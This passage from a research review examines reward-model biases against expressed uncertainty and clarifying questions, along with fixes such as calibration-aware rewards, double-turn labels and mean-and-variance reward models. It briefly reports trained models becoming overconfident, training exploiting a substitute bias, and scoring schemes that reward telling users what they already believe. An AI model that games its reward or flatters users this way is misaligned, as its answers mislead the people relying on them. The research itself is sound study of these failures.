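Average accuracy on RewardBench2, which covers a wider range of prompts, stayed at 70.1%. The repair changed the preferred response in 257 of the benchmark's cases. GPT-5.1, used as an automated judge, rated the newly preferred responses at 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the responses they replaced. The repair therefore had a modest effect in the intended direction outside the original questions.

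A related test shows that the method can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured how closely the reward model's preference for higher confidence matched its ability to answer the question (a correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is none). Removing the directions for the three confidence levels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35. Developers would therefore have to tune the method for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

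### Training models to state their confidence

A model can also express doubt as a number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other with a score from 7 to 10. The reward models they tested consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the dataset marked the response as worse.

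Leng and colleagues compared high confidence with low confidence, not with a response that said nothing about confidence, so their result need not conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that raters don't like added certainty. OpenAssistant's reward model also scored confident wording above uncertain wording, but it scored plain wording above both. All these results are compatible with a penalty for stated doubt and no reward for stated certainty.

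Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to training. The first fine-tunes the reward model on four versions of each record: the chosen and rejected responses, each with high and low stated confidence. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns a lead in score into a chance of being chosen. The first term teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen response, and the second teaches it to prefer low confidence on the rejected one. This resembles the two ends of the ideal ordering, with "chosen" in place of "correct" and "rejected" in place of "wrong". Developers can therefore use ordinary preference data without an answer key.

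The second change leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the response's score with the confidence statement removed, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, a response with an r of 3 gets an adjusted score of 3.8 when the stated confidence is 0.9 and 2.2 when it is 0.1. A response with an r of 1 gets 0.2 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 at 0.1. Stating high confidence therefore raises the adjusted score only when r is above average.

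Both methods generally improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, ordinary training left Llama3-8B with an average gap of 17 points between the two. The first method reduced the gap to 12 points and the second to 5, with accuracy close to 77% in all three cases. The methods helped much less on mathematics problems that the model had to answer without showing its working. It got only 10–12% of them right, but its stated confidence was still usually high, and the gap fell from 88 points to 84 with the first method and 80 with the second.

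### Whether the bias reaches the trained model

Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that training passes a reward model's bias on to the language model. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, models used uncertain expressions more often than confident ones before reward training, and confident ones more often afterwards. Leng and colleagues found that models' stated confidence shifted towards the top of the scale after training on preferences.

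Higher confidence doesn't always mean worse calibration, though. Leng and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on six datasets, using two styles of prompt for each. Ordinary reward training reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy in nine of the twelve tests, and accuracy rose in all nine, so some of the added confidence may have been justified. Results were mixed for Mistral-7B, the other model they trained.

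Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that lost 27 points of accuracy when correct answers were hedged. After 600 steps of ordinary training, the Llama model's expressed confidence and accuracy were still at their starting levels, despite the reward model's strong bias.

This changed when the researchers added a penalty for long responses. Responses became shorter, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. One plausible explanation is that hedges take up words, so a length penalty and a dislike of hedging both discourage them.

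Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can lead training to exploit another, and that tests on a fixed set of responses can't detect this. This concern also applies to the hedging repair, which changes scores along one direction. Fein and colleagues tested the repair by scoring existing responses, not by training a model with the repaired scores. A model trained with those scores might hedge where that is useful, or might attach "I'm not sure" to everything, particularly if the repair overcorrects. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the corrected reward model, by training or by picking the highest-scoring of many drafts, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

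### Whether people dislike uncertain advice

If raters disliked uncertainty itself, reward models would be copying a human preference, even if they exaggerated it. Psychologists have tested whether people dislike uncertainty in advice from other people and from statistical models. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice, forecast uncertain events, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers.

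Participants rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure". But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one event "more likely" than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that participants did, however, dislike it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably". When choosing directly between advisers, most participants favoured one whose advice included uncertainty.

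*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) measured whether people followed advice, because people can also rate advice highly without following it. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants made forecasts, mostly about sports games, and earned bonuses for accuracy. They then saw a forecast from another source, usually a statistical model. For example, some participants saw only a prediction that two teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

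In all but one study, people were more likely to follow the forecast when it came with a range, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that the range makes the source more credible and helps people notice when their own guess is unreasonable. But they also review earlier research suggesting that people often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and tend to prefer overconfident advisers when they can't easily check who was right. Raters who compare answers on unfamiliar subjects often can't easily check them either.

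These studies suggest that wording matters a great deal. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think..." is close to the phrases that people marked down in 2018. It casts doubt on the speaker without indicating how much. A reply such as "Port Vila, about 80% likely" might do better with raters, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues tested raters' reactions to it. Leng and colleagues tested numerical confidence scores and found that reward models penalised low ones, although a bare "Confidence: 2" after an answer is much less informative than a range.

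The comparison with forecasting is also limited, because results about forecasts may not carry over to trivia. Nobody knows the score of a game before it is played, so a forecaster can show an understanding of the game by giving a range. The capital of Vanuatu is a settled fact, so an adviser who gives a probability for it is admitting a gap in their knowledge. People may reasonably prefer a source without that gap, but this doesn't make a false claim of certainty any more useful.

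### When no answer is known to be correct

The ideal ordering requires a known correct answer. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied tasks with checkable answers, although many important tasks lack them. In the care-home request, the ordering can apply to a claim about how often 84-year-olds are injured in falls, but it can't rank "Yes, move him" against "No, let him stay" unless someone first decides which is correct.

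A numerical probability isn't an obvious substitute, either. Events can support or contradict a forecast such as "There is a 70% chance that he will fall again this year", but they can't test "There is a 70% chance that you should move him" in the same way.

Developers could still apply both kinds of correction to such requests. The activation repair needs only hedged and direct versions of the same sentence, so it would also change the scores of moral verdicts. It might stop a reward model from penalising "I'm not sure, but I think a move is probably right", but developers would have no answer key for checking whether the new score was better.

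Leng and colleagues' first method would have a different problem, because it treats the response that raters chose as the one that deserves confidence. Suppose 100 raters compare "Move him" with "Let him stay", and 55 choose the first. For "Move him", 55 records would then favour high stated confidence and 45 would favour low, so the reward model would learn to favour high confidence by that margin. For "Let him stay", it would learn to favour low confidence by the same margin. The model's stated confidence would then reflect how many raters agreed with a verdict, and the family could easily mistake it for the chance that the verdict is right.

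## Judging a clarifying question before or after the user replies

A rater comparing a direct answer to the care-home request with a clarifying question can see the whole answer, but can't see how the user would reply to the question or what advice would follow. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that this makes it hard to judge what a question is worth. Raters may therefore favour complete but presumptuous answers, which assume one reading of the request without checking it.

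The researchers offer this explanation as speculation and didn't measure raters. They used Starling, a public reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons using AI feedback, to represent judgments of a single turn. In the main experiment, Starling only ranked clarifying questions against each other, so the results can't show whether judges who see one turn prefer direct answers. The explanation could account for the small margin for direct advice in HH-RLHF, but so could poor questions. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could have the same raters choose between the first replies, then between the finished exchanges.

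### From simulated replies to a preference label

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose "double-turn" preference labels, which extend the comparison to the model's next answer. The procedure has six steps:

1. Take a question for which human annotators have recorded one or more correct answers, and create one simulated user for each distinct answer.
2. Have the model write several clarifying questions and a direct answer.
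3. Have a second model play each user and reply to each clarifying question in line with the answer that user wants.
4. Generate a final answer from the original question, the clarifying question and the reply.
5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users whose final answer exactly matches the one they wanted, and score the direct answer by the same measure.
6. Prefer the response with the higher score. If a clarifying question and the direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

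One of the paper's examples is "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 named association footballers in the Saudi league, and Google's Gemini named an American football quarterback. Suppose 50% of users mean association football, 30% American football and 20% Australian rules. The direct answer names an association footballer, and the clarifying question asks which sport the user means. The table shows the share of users who get the answer they wanted.

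| What the judge sees | Direct answer | Clarifying question | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next turn only | 50% | 0% | Direct answer |
| The finished exchange, if the model can name all three players | 50% | 100% | Clarifying question |
| The finished exchange, if it can't name the Australian rules player | 50% | 80% | Clarifying question |
| The finished exchange, if it can name only the association footballer | 50% | 50% | Direct answer (tie) |

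The first row assumes that judges give a question no credit for what might follow, but real raters could be more generous. A rater who meant American football gets no useful answer from either first reply, and might well choose the question. If all such raters did so, the choices would split 50–50. For raters to favour the direct answer, some of them must accept a confident answer to a question they didn't ask, or fail to notice that the request has other readings. Missing the other readings is quite plausible, since raters often judge requests that other people wrote.

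The last row shows that a double-turn label also depends on how well the model can use the reply, which fits Baan and colleagues' results.

Unlike this example, the original method creates one simulated user per distinct answer, so each sport would count for a third, however few people meant it. Equal weighting makes clarifying questions look more useful when one reading is much more common than the others. If 98% of users meant association football, the direct answer would satisfy 98% of them but score only 33%.

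Even with the true shares, a question that raised the figure from 98% to 100% would win, although it would delay nearly everyone for no benefit. The method counts the interruption against a question only in a tie.

The comparison also leaves out multi-view answers. A reply naming all three players would satisfy every user, and Zhang, Knox and Choi acknowledge that such a reply may be better when there are only a few readings. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) reports a small test of this choice. For each of 100 ambiguous questions, three annotators compared seeing the answers to every reading with answering a clarifying question and then seeing only the matching answer.

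A majority of the three annotators preferred the clarifying question in 59% of cases and the full list in 33%, with no majority in the rest. All three preferred the list for only five questions, none of which had more than three readings. This suggests that people can value a clarifying question when they judge the whole exchange. But the test assumed that the final answer would fit, and it didn't include a direct answer based on one reading.

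### Results on ambiguous trivia

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested their method on AmbigQA, a set of real Google search questions with annotated answers. Of the 1,960 test questions, 788 had one answer and 1,172 were ambiguous. The ambiguous ones averaged 3.7 answers each. The researchers first trained three small open models on clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then on comparisons between questions, using either Starling's rankings or double-turn labels. The table gives F1, which measures how well the system's answers match the expected ones, with 100 being a perfect match.

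| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Clarifying questions, without preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Clarifying questions, with Starling's rankings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Clarifying questions, with double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels outperformed rankings from the Starling reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Starling's rankings barely helped Llama 3 or Gemma, which suggests that a reward model trained on single turns is poor at identifying which questions will be useful.

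Some of the improvement may come from hints given by the simulated user. On questions with only one correct answer, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked a question first. The researchers conclude that asking can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. But GPT-4, which played the user in these tests, already had the answer. The researchers threw out replies that stated it outright, but the remaining replies could still contain hints. Real users who ask trivia questions usually don't know the answer and couldn't give such hints.

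The researchers also trained models to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering directly. Llama 2 asked for clarification on 56% of questions and had an F1 score of 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. It scored far higher when it always asked, partly because F1 includes no penalty for an extra turn.

Zhang, Knox and Choi report a 3% improvement over existing methods in deciding when to ask. They measured how often a model directly answered unambiguous questions that it could answer correctly. Their Llama 2 model scored 61.9%, compared with 60.1% for a prompting method and 57.7% for a separately trained classifier. The classifier agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous more often than their model did (59.0% against 53.7%). They explain that their model avoids asking when it couldn't use the reply.

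*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly distinguishes choosing to ask from answering correctly after the user replies, and identifies answering correctly as the remaining bottleneck. A low double-turn score can therefore mean that the question was bad or that the model handled a good reply badly.

### Rewards for whole conversations

Later methods look further ahead. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also attribute models' preference for direct answers to rewards for single responses. They simulate several continuations of the conversation after each candidate response, and average this reward over them:

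task success − penalty for length + automated judge's rating of interactivity

In one of their coding examples, the choice of reward reverses the judgment. A simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response provides code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested, and the other asks about the user's requirements. An automated judge of helpfulness scored the code higher. When the reward included two or three further turns, the question scored much higher, because the user's reply led to correct code. This is close to what Zhang, Knox and Choi suspected about raters, although it is one selected example with an automated judge.

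Wu and colleagues report average relative gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity over the best baseline across document editing, coding and mathematics. Some of these are gains on low scores, such as the rise in accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5%.

When the researchers tested the coding-trained model on a different question-answering dataset, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it handled only 72% of the unambiguous questions correctly, down from 90%, because it often asked when it should have answered.

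Wu and colleagues also had 201 online workers write documents with one of three assistants. Users of the new model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model. Those who used the original model with instructions to ask questions took longer than either group, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". These results show that people can like an assistant that asks questions when they experience the whole conversation. The new model also made suggestions and guided the writing, so the questions may explain only part of the improvement.

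Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, give each question its own reward. They started with 4,930 complete requests to a commercial assistant and removed information from them, so they knew exactly what was missing. Their reward for a question has two parts:

reward = information gained now + average value of the conversations that could follow

The first part is the number of missing items that the user's reply supplies, up to a limit. The second is a score for how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, minus a penalty for each turn. Asking a question therefore adds a penalty even when there is no tie.

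Before training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question on about 2% of vague requests. Afterwards, it asked on 88% of those with an unclear goal and 91% of those that also lacked details, but on only 5% of complete requests. Instructing the original model to ask more worked much less well. It asked on 38–47% of vague requests but also on 43% of complete ones, so the instruction barely helped it identify which requests needed a question.

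Removing the second part of the reward lowered the quality of final answers from 0.64 to 0.58 on requests with an unclear goal, and from 0.67 to 0.60 on the vaguest requests. The information gained per question hardly changed. Looking ahead therefore seems to help a model ask for information that matters for the answer.

Without further training, the improvement carried over only partly to AmbigQA, where the model asked for clarification on 16% of ambiguous questions, up from 1%. The main results depend on simulated users who always cooperate, so the researchers regard their gains as an upper bound.

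Rater bias may not be the only reason training discourages questions. *ICPO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to seek clarification, and compares its method with training on answers that a program can check. That kind of training uses no raters, but a question still earns nothing if only a final answer can be rewarded. The paper's method, which adjusts training for ambiguous instructions, improved multi-turn conversation by 75% on average.

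### When the user can correct a wrong guess

Double-turn labels don't account for what happens after the model answers, when real users can often reply, "No, I meant American football." *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does. It estimates how much a user's answer to a question would improve the final result, then subtracts a penalty for making the user read the question and reply. It asks only if the remaining value is higher than the value of answering now, which includes the chance that the user will correct a mistake.

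In the football example, suppose the right answer is worth 1 point, and each reply to a question or correction of an answer subtracts 0.1. The model can name all three players.

- If users can't make corrections, answering directly is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
- If every user with a wrong answer corrects it, half of them pay 0.1, so answering directly is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The direct answer is now better.
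- If only 80% of those users correct it, answering directly is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.86. Asking is better again.

In a test with Llama-3.1-8B and simulated users, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system was the only one that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers. A rater who prefers a direct answer may therefore be right, even when the request is ambiguous. But this depends on users noticing the mistake. Someone who asked about football will notice at once if the answer is about the wrong sport, but a family given bad advice about a care home might not realise it's bad.

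### Whether people judge finished exchanges better

People's judgments can change greatly once they know the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with shopping advice, though not with clarifying questions. They trained one chatbot on simulated judgments made immediately after a conversation, and another on judgments made after a simulated outcome. Then 200 people used the chatbots to choose products that met a stated requirement, such as 8K resolution. They rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

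Ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate judgments fell from 3.74 to 2.65. Ratings of the other barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. The regret rate, which the researchers measured by whether buyers would keep or return the product, was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. Immediate ratings were therefore a poor guide to which chatbot had given better advice.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how clarifying questions affect people's judgment of the final answer. The experiment had 180 participants and covered everyday decisions such as buying earbuds, renting a flat and planning a trip. Half received a recommendation straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences.

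Each participant worked through three decisions. One recommendation met all the stated requirements, and the other two each violated one requirement. For example, a smart lock might arrive in two weeks when the participant needed it within one week. Participants could spot the fault by comparing the recommendation with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
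|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that it understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading each recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant. The effect was about half a standard deviation for reading time (d = −0.54), somewhat smaller for overall acceptance (d = 0.38), and about a quarter of a standard deviation for satisfaction. Participants who answered questions also named the fault less often when they requested changes, in 30% of faulty cases compared with 38%, but this difference could be due to chance. Trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly either.

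Acceptance rose by about as much for correct recommendations (15 points) as for faulty ones (13 points). The questions therefore seem to have made people more accepting in general, without making them much worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The harm would depend on how often an assistant makes mistakes and how serious they are. Two-thirds of the recommendations in the experiment were faulty, probably far more than people expect from an assistant.

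Participants who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a recommendation when its fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). A question about whether someone wants to install a lock themselves doesn't address whether the lock will arrive on time, but it may have made people feel that they had already dealt with installation.

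The questions were unusually good, because the researchers kept only the 18 they rated most relevant from 54 written by GPT-5. The assistant also used participants' answers to personalise its recommendations, whereas the other group received options chosen at random. Some of the extra acceptance was therefore reasonable, because the recommendations fitted people's preferences better. Requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% of cases to 11%. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of personalisation, and participants didn't have to live with their choices.

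The results still show a problem with asking people to rate finished exchanges. While raters who see only the first turn may undervalue a clarifying question because they can't see its benefits, people who complete the exchange may overvalue it because they feel understood and check the answer less carefully. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a satisfaction rating would have favoured asking, even though people who answered questions accepted more faulty recommendations.

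The experiment also suggests that developers can't always rely on users to correct mistakes. Even without questions, participants accepted 39% of faulty recommendations unchanged. In the football example, asking is better if more than about 11% of users with a wrong answer fail to correct it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because users may notice a misread request more easily than a recommendation that breaks a requirement.

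### What counts as the outcome when values are missing

Double-turn labels need a correct final answer for each user. For the football question, the user's reply clarifies which question the model should answer, and the facts determine the answer. In the care-home case, a reply about the doctor's assessment could work similarly. But a reply such as "I care most about his safety" may reveal which verdict the user wants to hear.

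Suppose that 55% of users would endorse moving the father and 45% would endorse letting him stay, and a developer treats each user's own verdict as the correct answer. Always answering "Move him" would score 55%. Asking "Which matters more to you, his safety or his freedom?" and then giving each user the matching verdict would score 100%. This scoring would reward the model for telling users what they already believed, and the father's own view wouldn't affect it. Sharma and colleagues found that raters also reward telling people what they already believe.

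The method would work differently for users who haven't made up their minds. If they reply "I don't know, that's why I'm asking", the reply gives the model no new information, and it might fall back on "Move him". The question and the direct answer would then tie at 55%, and the direct answer would win under the tie rule. The model would learn to give an immediate verdict to the users least sure of their own view.

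Other measures of the outcome don't need a single correct answer, but each makes assumptions about values. One is the share of a user's preferences that the result satisfies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used this measure in a simulated household task where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Their system satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many. The measure works when preferences are fixed and belong to one person, but in the care-home case, the father's preferences and his child's may conflict.

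The child's preferences may also change during the conversation. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can emerge or change as people talk, but their benchmark keeps them fixed. A question about the father's freedom might lead the child to take that freedom more seriously. The question would then have influenced the preference the researchers used to score it.

Developers could wait and ask users whether they regret their decisions, as Liang and colleagues did in their shopping experiment. Their participants had an explicit requirement, so they could tell whether a purchase met it. A family's regret would depend partly on luck. If the father stayed at home and had a serious fall, they might regret a decision that had been reasonable at the time. If he moved, they would never learn what would have happened at home. He might also regret a decision that the rest of the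 family did not, or the reverse.

Agreement between models is another possible measure. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several models answer the same request, groups the answers by meaning, and measures disagreement as entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. A question scores well if a simulated reply to it reduces the entropy. This method requires no human preference labels or correct answers.

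Suppose ten models split evenly between "Move him" and "Let him stay". With natural logarithms, the entropy of their answers is 0.69. The user then replies that the father understands the risks. Nine models now say "Let him stay", and the entropy falls to 0.33. The question has affected the advice, but the score doesn't show whether the advice has improved. The entropy would also be 0.33 if nine models had said "Move him". If all ten had recommended the move from the start, the entropy would be zero, and this measure would give no reason to ask, however much people disagree about such cases.

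## Automated judges on requests with several readings

Developers often replace raters with an automated judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses. They usually check a judge by how often it agrees with people. But people often disagree about responses to a request with several readings, so a judge that always names a winner agrees with only some of them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how reward models and automated judges handle these disagreements.

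### How often raters disagree, and about what

The researchers obtained the individual ratings behind two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could record a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers used the differences between scores to work out preferences for about 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as "diverging" if raters preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

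They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Underspecified requests contributed to 20% and 22%, or roughly 8% and 5% of all pairs. These shares are rough because the samples were small and the three researchers who labelled them agreed only moderately.

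For most of the underspecified requests in this count, the two models answered different readings of the request. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which is a database server. One model described how robust and scalable it was, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Raters who split over such a pair disagree about what the user meant, and their disagreement is little evidence of whether they would have welcomed a clarifying question.

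Some disagreement also depends on which raters a developer hires. Two of MultiPref's four raters were crowdworkers and two were screened experts. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. When the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

Evidence from medicine links disagreement more directly to missing information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed cases in which doctors, usually two, judged whether a model's answer to a health question met a stated criterion. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.2% when it involved no uncertainty, and 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself.

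Of the seven groups of criteria, those on seeking context produced the most disagreement among doctors (30.0%) and those on hedging the least (19.2%). Doctors apparently find it harder to agree on whether a model asked for the right information than on whether it expressed the right amount of doubt. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Dataset builders often remove disagreements before anyone trains on the data. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments per pair on a scale from −3 to 3 and kept the three that agreed best. If even those differed by more than 2, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Their guidelines told raters that the conversation might continue and that a clarifying question is sometimes the best response. That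 instruction should lead raters to favor good questions, but if some follow it and others strongly prefer a direct answer, the filter may discard the pair.

### A reward model with a mean and a variance

Standard reward models score two responses nearly as far apart when raters strongly disagree about which is better as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict a single helpfulness score on the 1–5 scale. The average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, and 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite responses.

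Small gaps between scores did not help identify pairs that people disagreed on. None of the single-score models the researchers tried, including two large public ones, did better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.40 and 0.49.

A single score per response can't separate indifferent raters from evenly divided ones in any case. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the reward model predict two numbers for each response: a mean μ, for how good raters think it is on average, and a standard deviation σ, for how much their opinions vary. The difference between the scores of responses A and B then follows a normal distribution:

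r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The first term in the brackets is the mean of the difference and the second is its variance. The correlation ρ accounts for raters judging similar responses alike. During training, the researchers set ρ to the share of raters who called a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a significant preference for A. Differences below −0.5 count for B in the same way. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of raters with that verdict, and training brings these shares closer to the real ones.

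Suppose a direct answer and a clarifying question about the care home have the same mean, and ρ is zero. The table shows the model's predictions for two values of σ.

| σ of each response | Tie | Slight preference, each side | Significant preference, each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 17% | 24% |

A Bradley–Terry model would give the direct answer a 50% chance of winning in both cases. The new model can distinguish the second case, where nearly half of raters have strong but opposing preferences. To flag such pairs, the researchers compute |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where λ is a weight they tune on separate data. Low values suggest that raters disagree about the pair.

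On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model had an AUC of 0.62, against 0.46 for a comparable Bradley–Terry model. On HelpSteer2, its AUC was 0.58, against 0.48 for the Bradley–Terry model, and a related model that predicts how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65. The mean-and-variance model was as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model at predicting which response a rater preferred, at about 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2.

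An AUC of 0.62 means that, given one contested pair and one agreed pair, the model picks out the contested one 62% of the time. This is an improvement, but the model is still a weak detector. The variance also doesn't show why raters disagree. Many disagreements in the training data concern length or format, so a high variance on the care-home pair might mean only that some raters found the direct answer too long.

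The researchers suggest removing pairs of answers that raters disagree on from training, or handling them differently. Removing them would keep a slim majority of raters from deciding how a model behaves, but it would also discard evidence about when people want clarifying questions.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models for a related fault, using a "Ties" subset of prompts with several valid answers. Part of the benchmark score depends on whether the reward gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the gaps among the valid ones. A similar test could treat a good clarifying question and a good multi-view answer as equally valid and check whether a reward model gives them similar scores.

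### Judges name a winner where people split

Zhang and colleagues next gave pairs from both datasets to an automated judge, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a popular automated benchmark. The judge could call a tie, and the table shows how often it picked a winner instead.

| Raters' verdicts on the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
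| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was about as decisive when raters strongly disagreed as when they agreed. It recognised many of the pairs that raters considered equally good, but it seems to have treated disagreement as if one response were still better. The researchers think an ideal judge would call a tie whenever preferences are likely to diverge. This goes too far for some pairs, because if three of four raters prefer one response, a judge that picks it has correctly identified the majority's preference. But its verdict would look the same if the raters had split evenly.

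Later judges have similar problems. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. It often picked the same winner as people did, but picked the opposite one 1,102 times.

Jha tested three models from 2026 as judges on MultiPref, showing each pair of responses in both orders. Gemma-4 reversed its preference on 23.7% of pairs when the order changed, and two versions of Qwen3.6 did so on 24.5% and 44.6%. A developer who runs only one order would record many of these as clear wins. When their verdicts were consistent, all three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points.

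The problem extends to moral questions. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas where no more than 70% of people gave the same answer. One dilemma is whether doctors should paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis. Five models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions, with "debatable" as an option. Each model then judged two short opposing arguments written by another copy of itself.

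All five judges were less neutral when comparing arguments than when answering the questions themselves, even though they could declare a tie. Choosing the better argument isn't quite the same as taking a side, and their choices depended partly on how well each case was argued. But the choices also followed patterns, such as favouring whichever option saved more lives. A judge like this could train another model to take sides on questions that the judge itself would treat as debatable.

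When the judges scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, some models became more neutral on moral dilemmas and others less, so the format of the judgment matters. Format also mattered when the models answered for themselves. In an early trial without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side.

Models' answers can reflect disagreement among people if the task includes an option for uncertainty. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models labelling court opinions chose "hard to say" more often on questions where the three human annotators disagreed. The models had no responses to compare, so this doesn't contradict the results above. It suggests that forcing a comparison hides uncertainty that a model could otherwise report. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proposes letting raters and judges mark every rating they consider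 reasonable, since a single forced choice loses that information.

Developers can also use several judges. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree with each other much more on texts that divide human annotators. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better. When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on about 86% of their descriptions of the responses, so they mostly differed over which qualities mattered. On the care-home request, judges might all recognise that one response asks a question but disagree about whether that makes it better, and a developer who consulted only one judge wouldn't see that disagreement.

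### Scores for multi-view answers and clarifying questions

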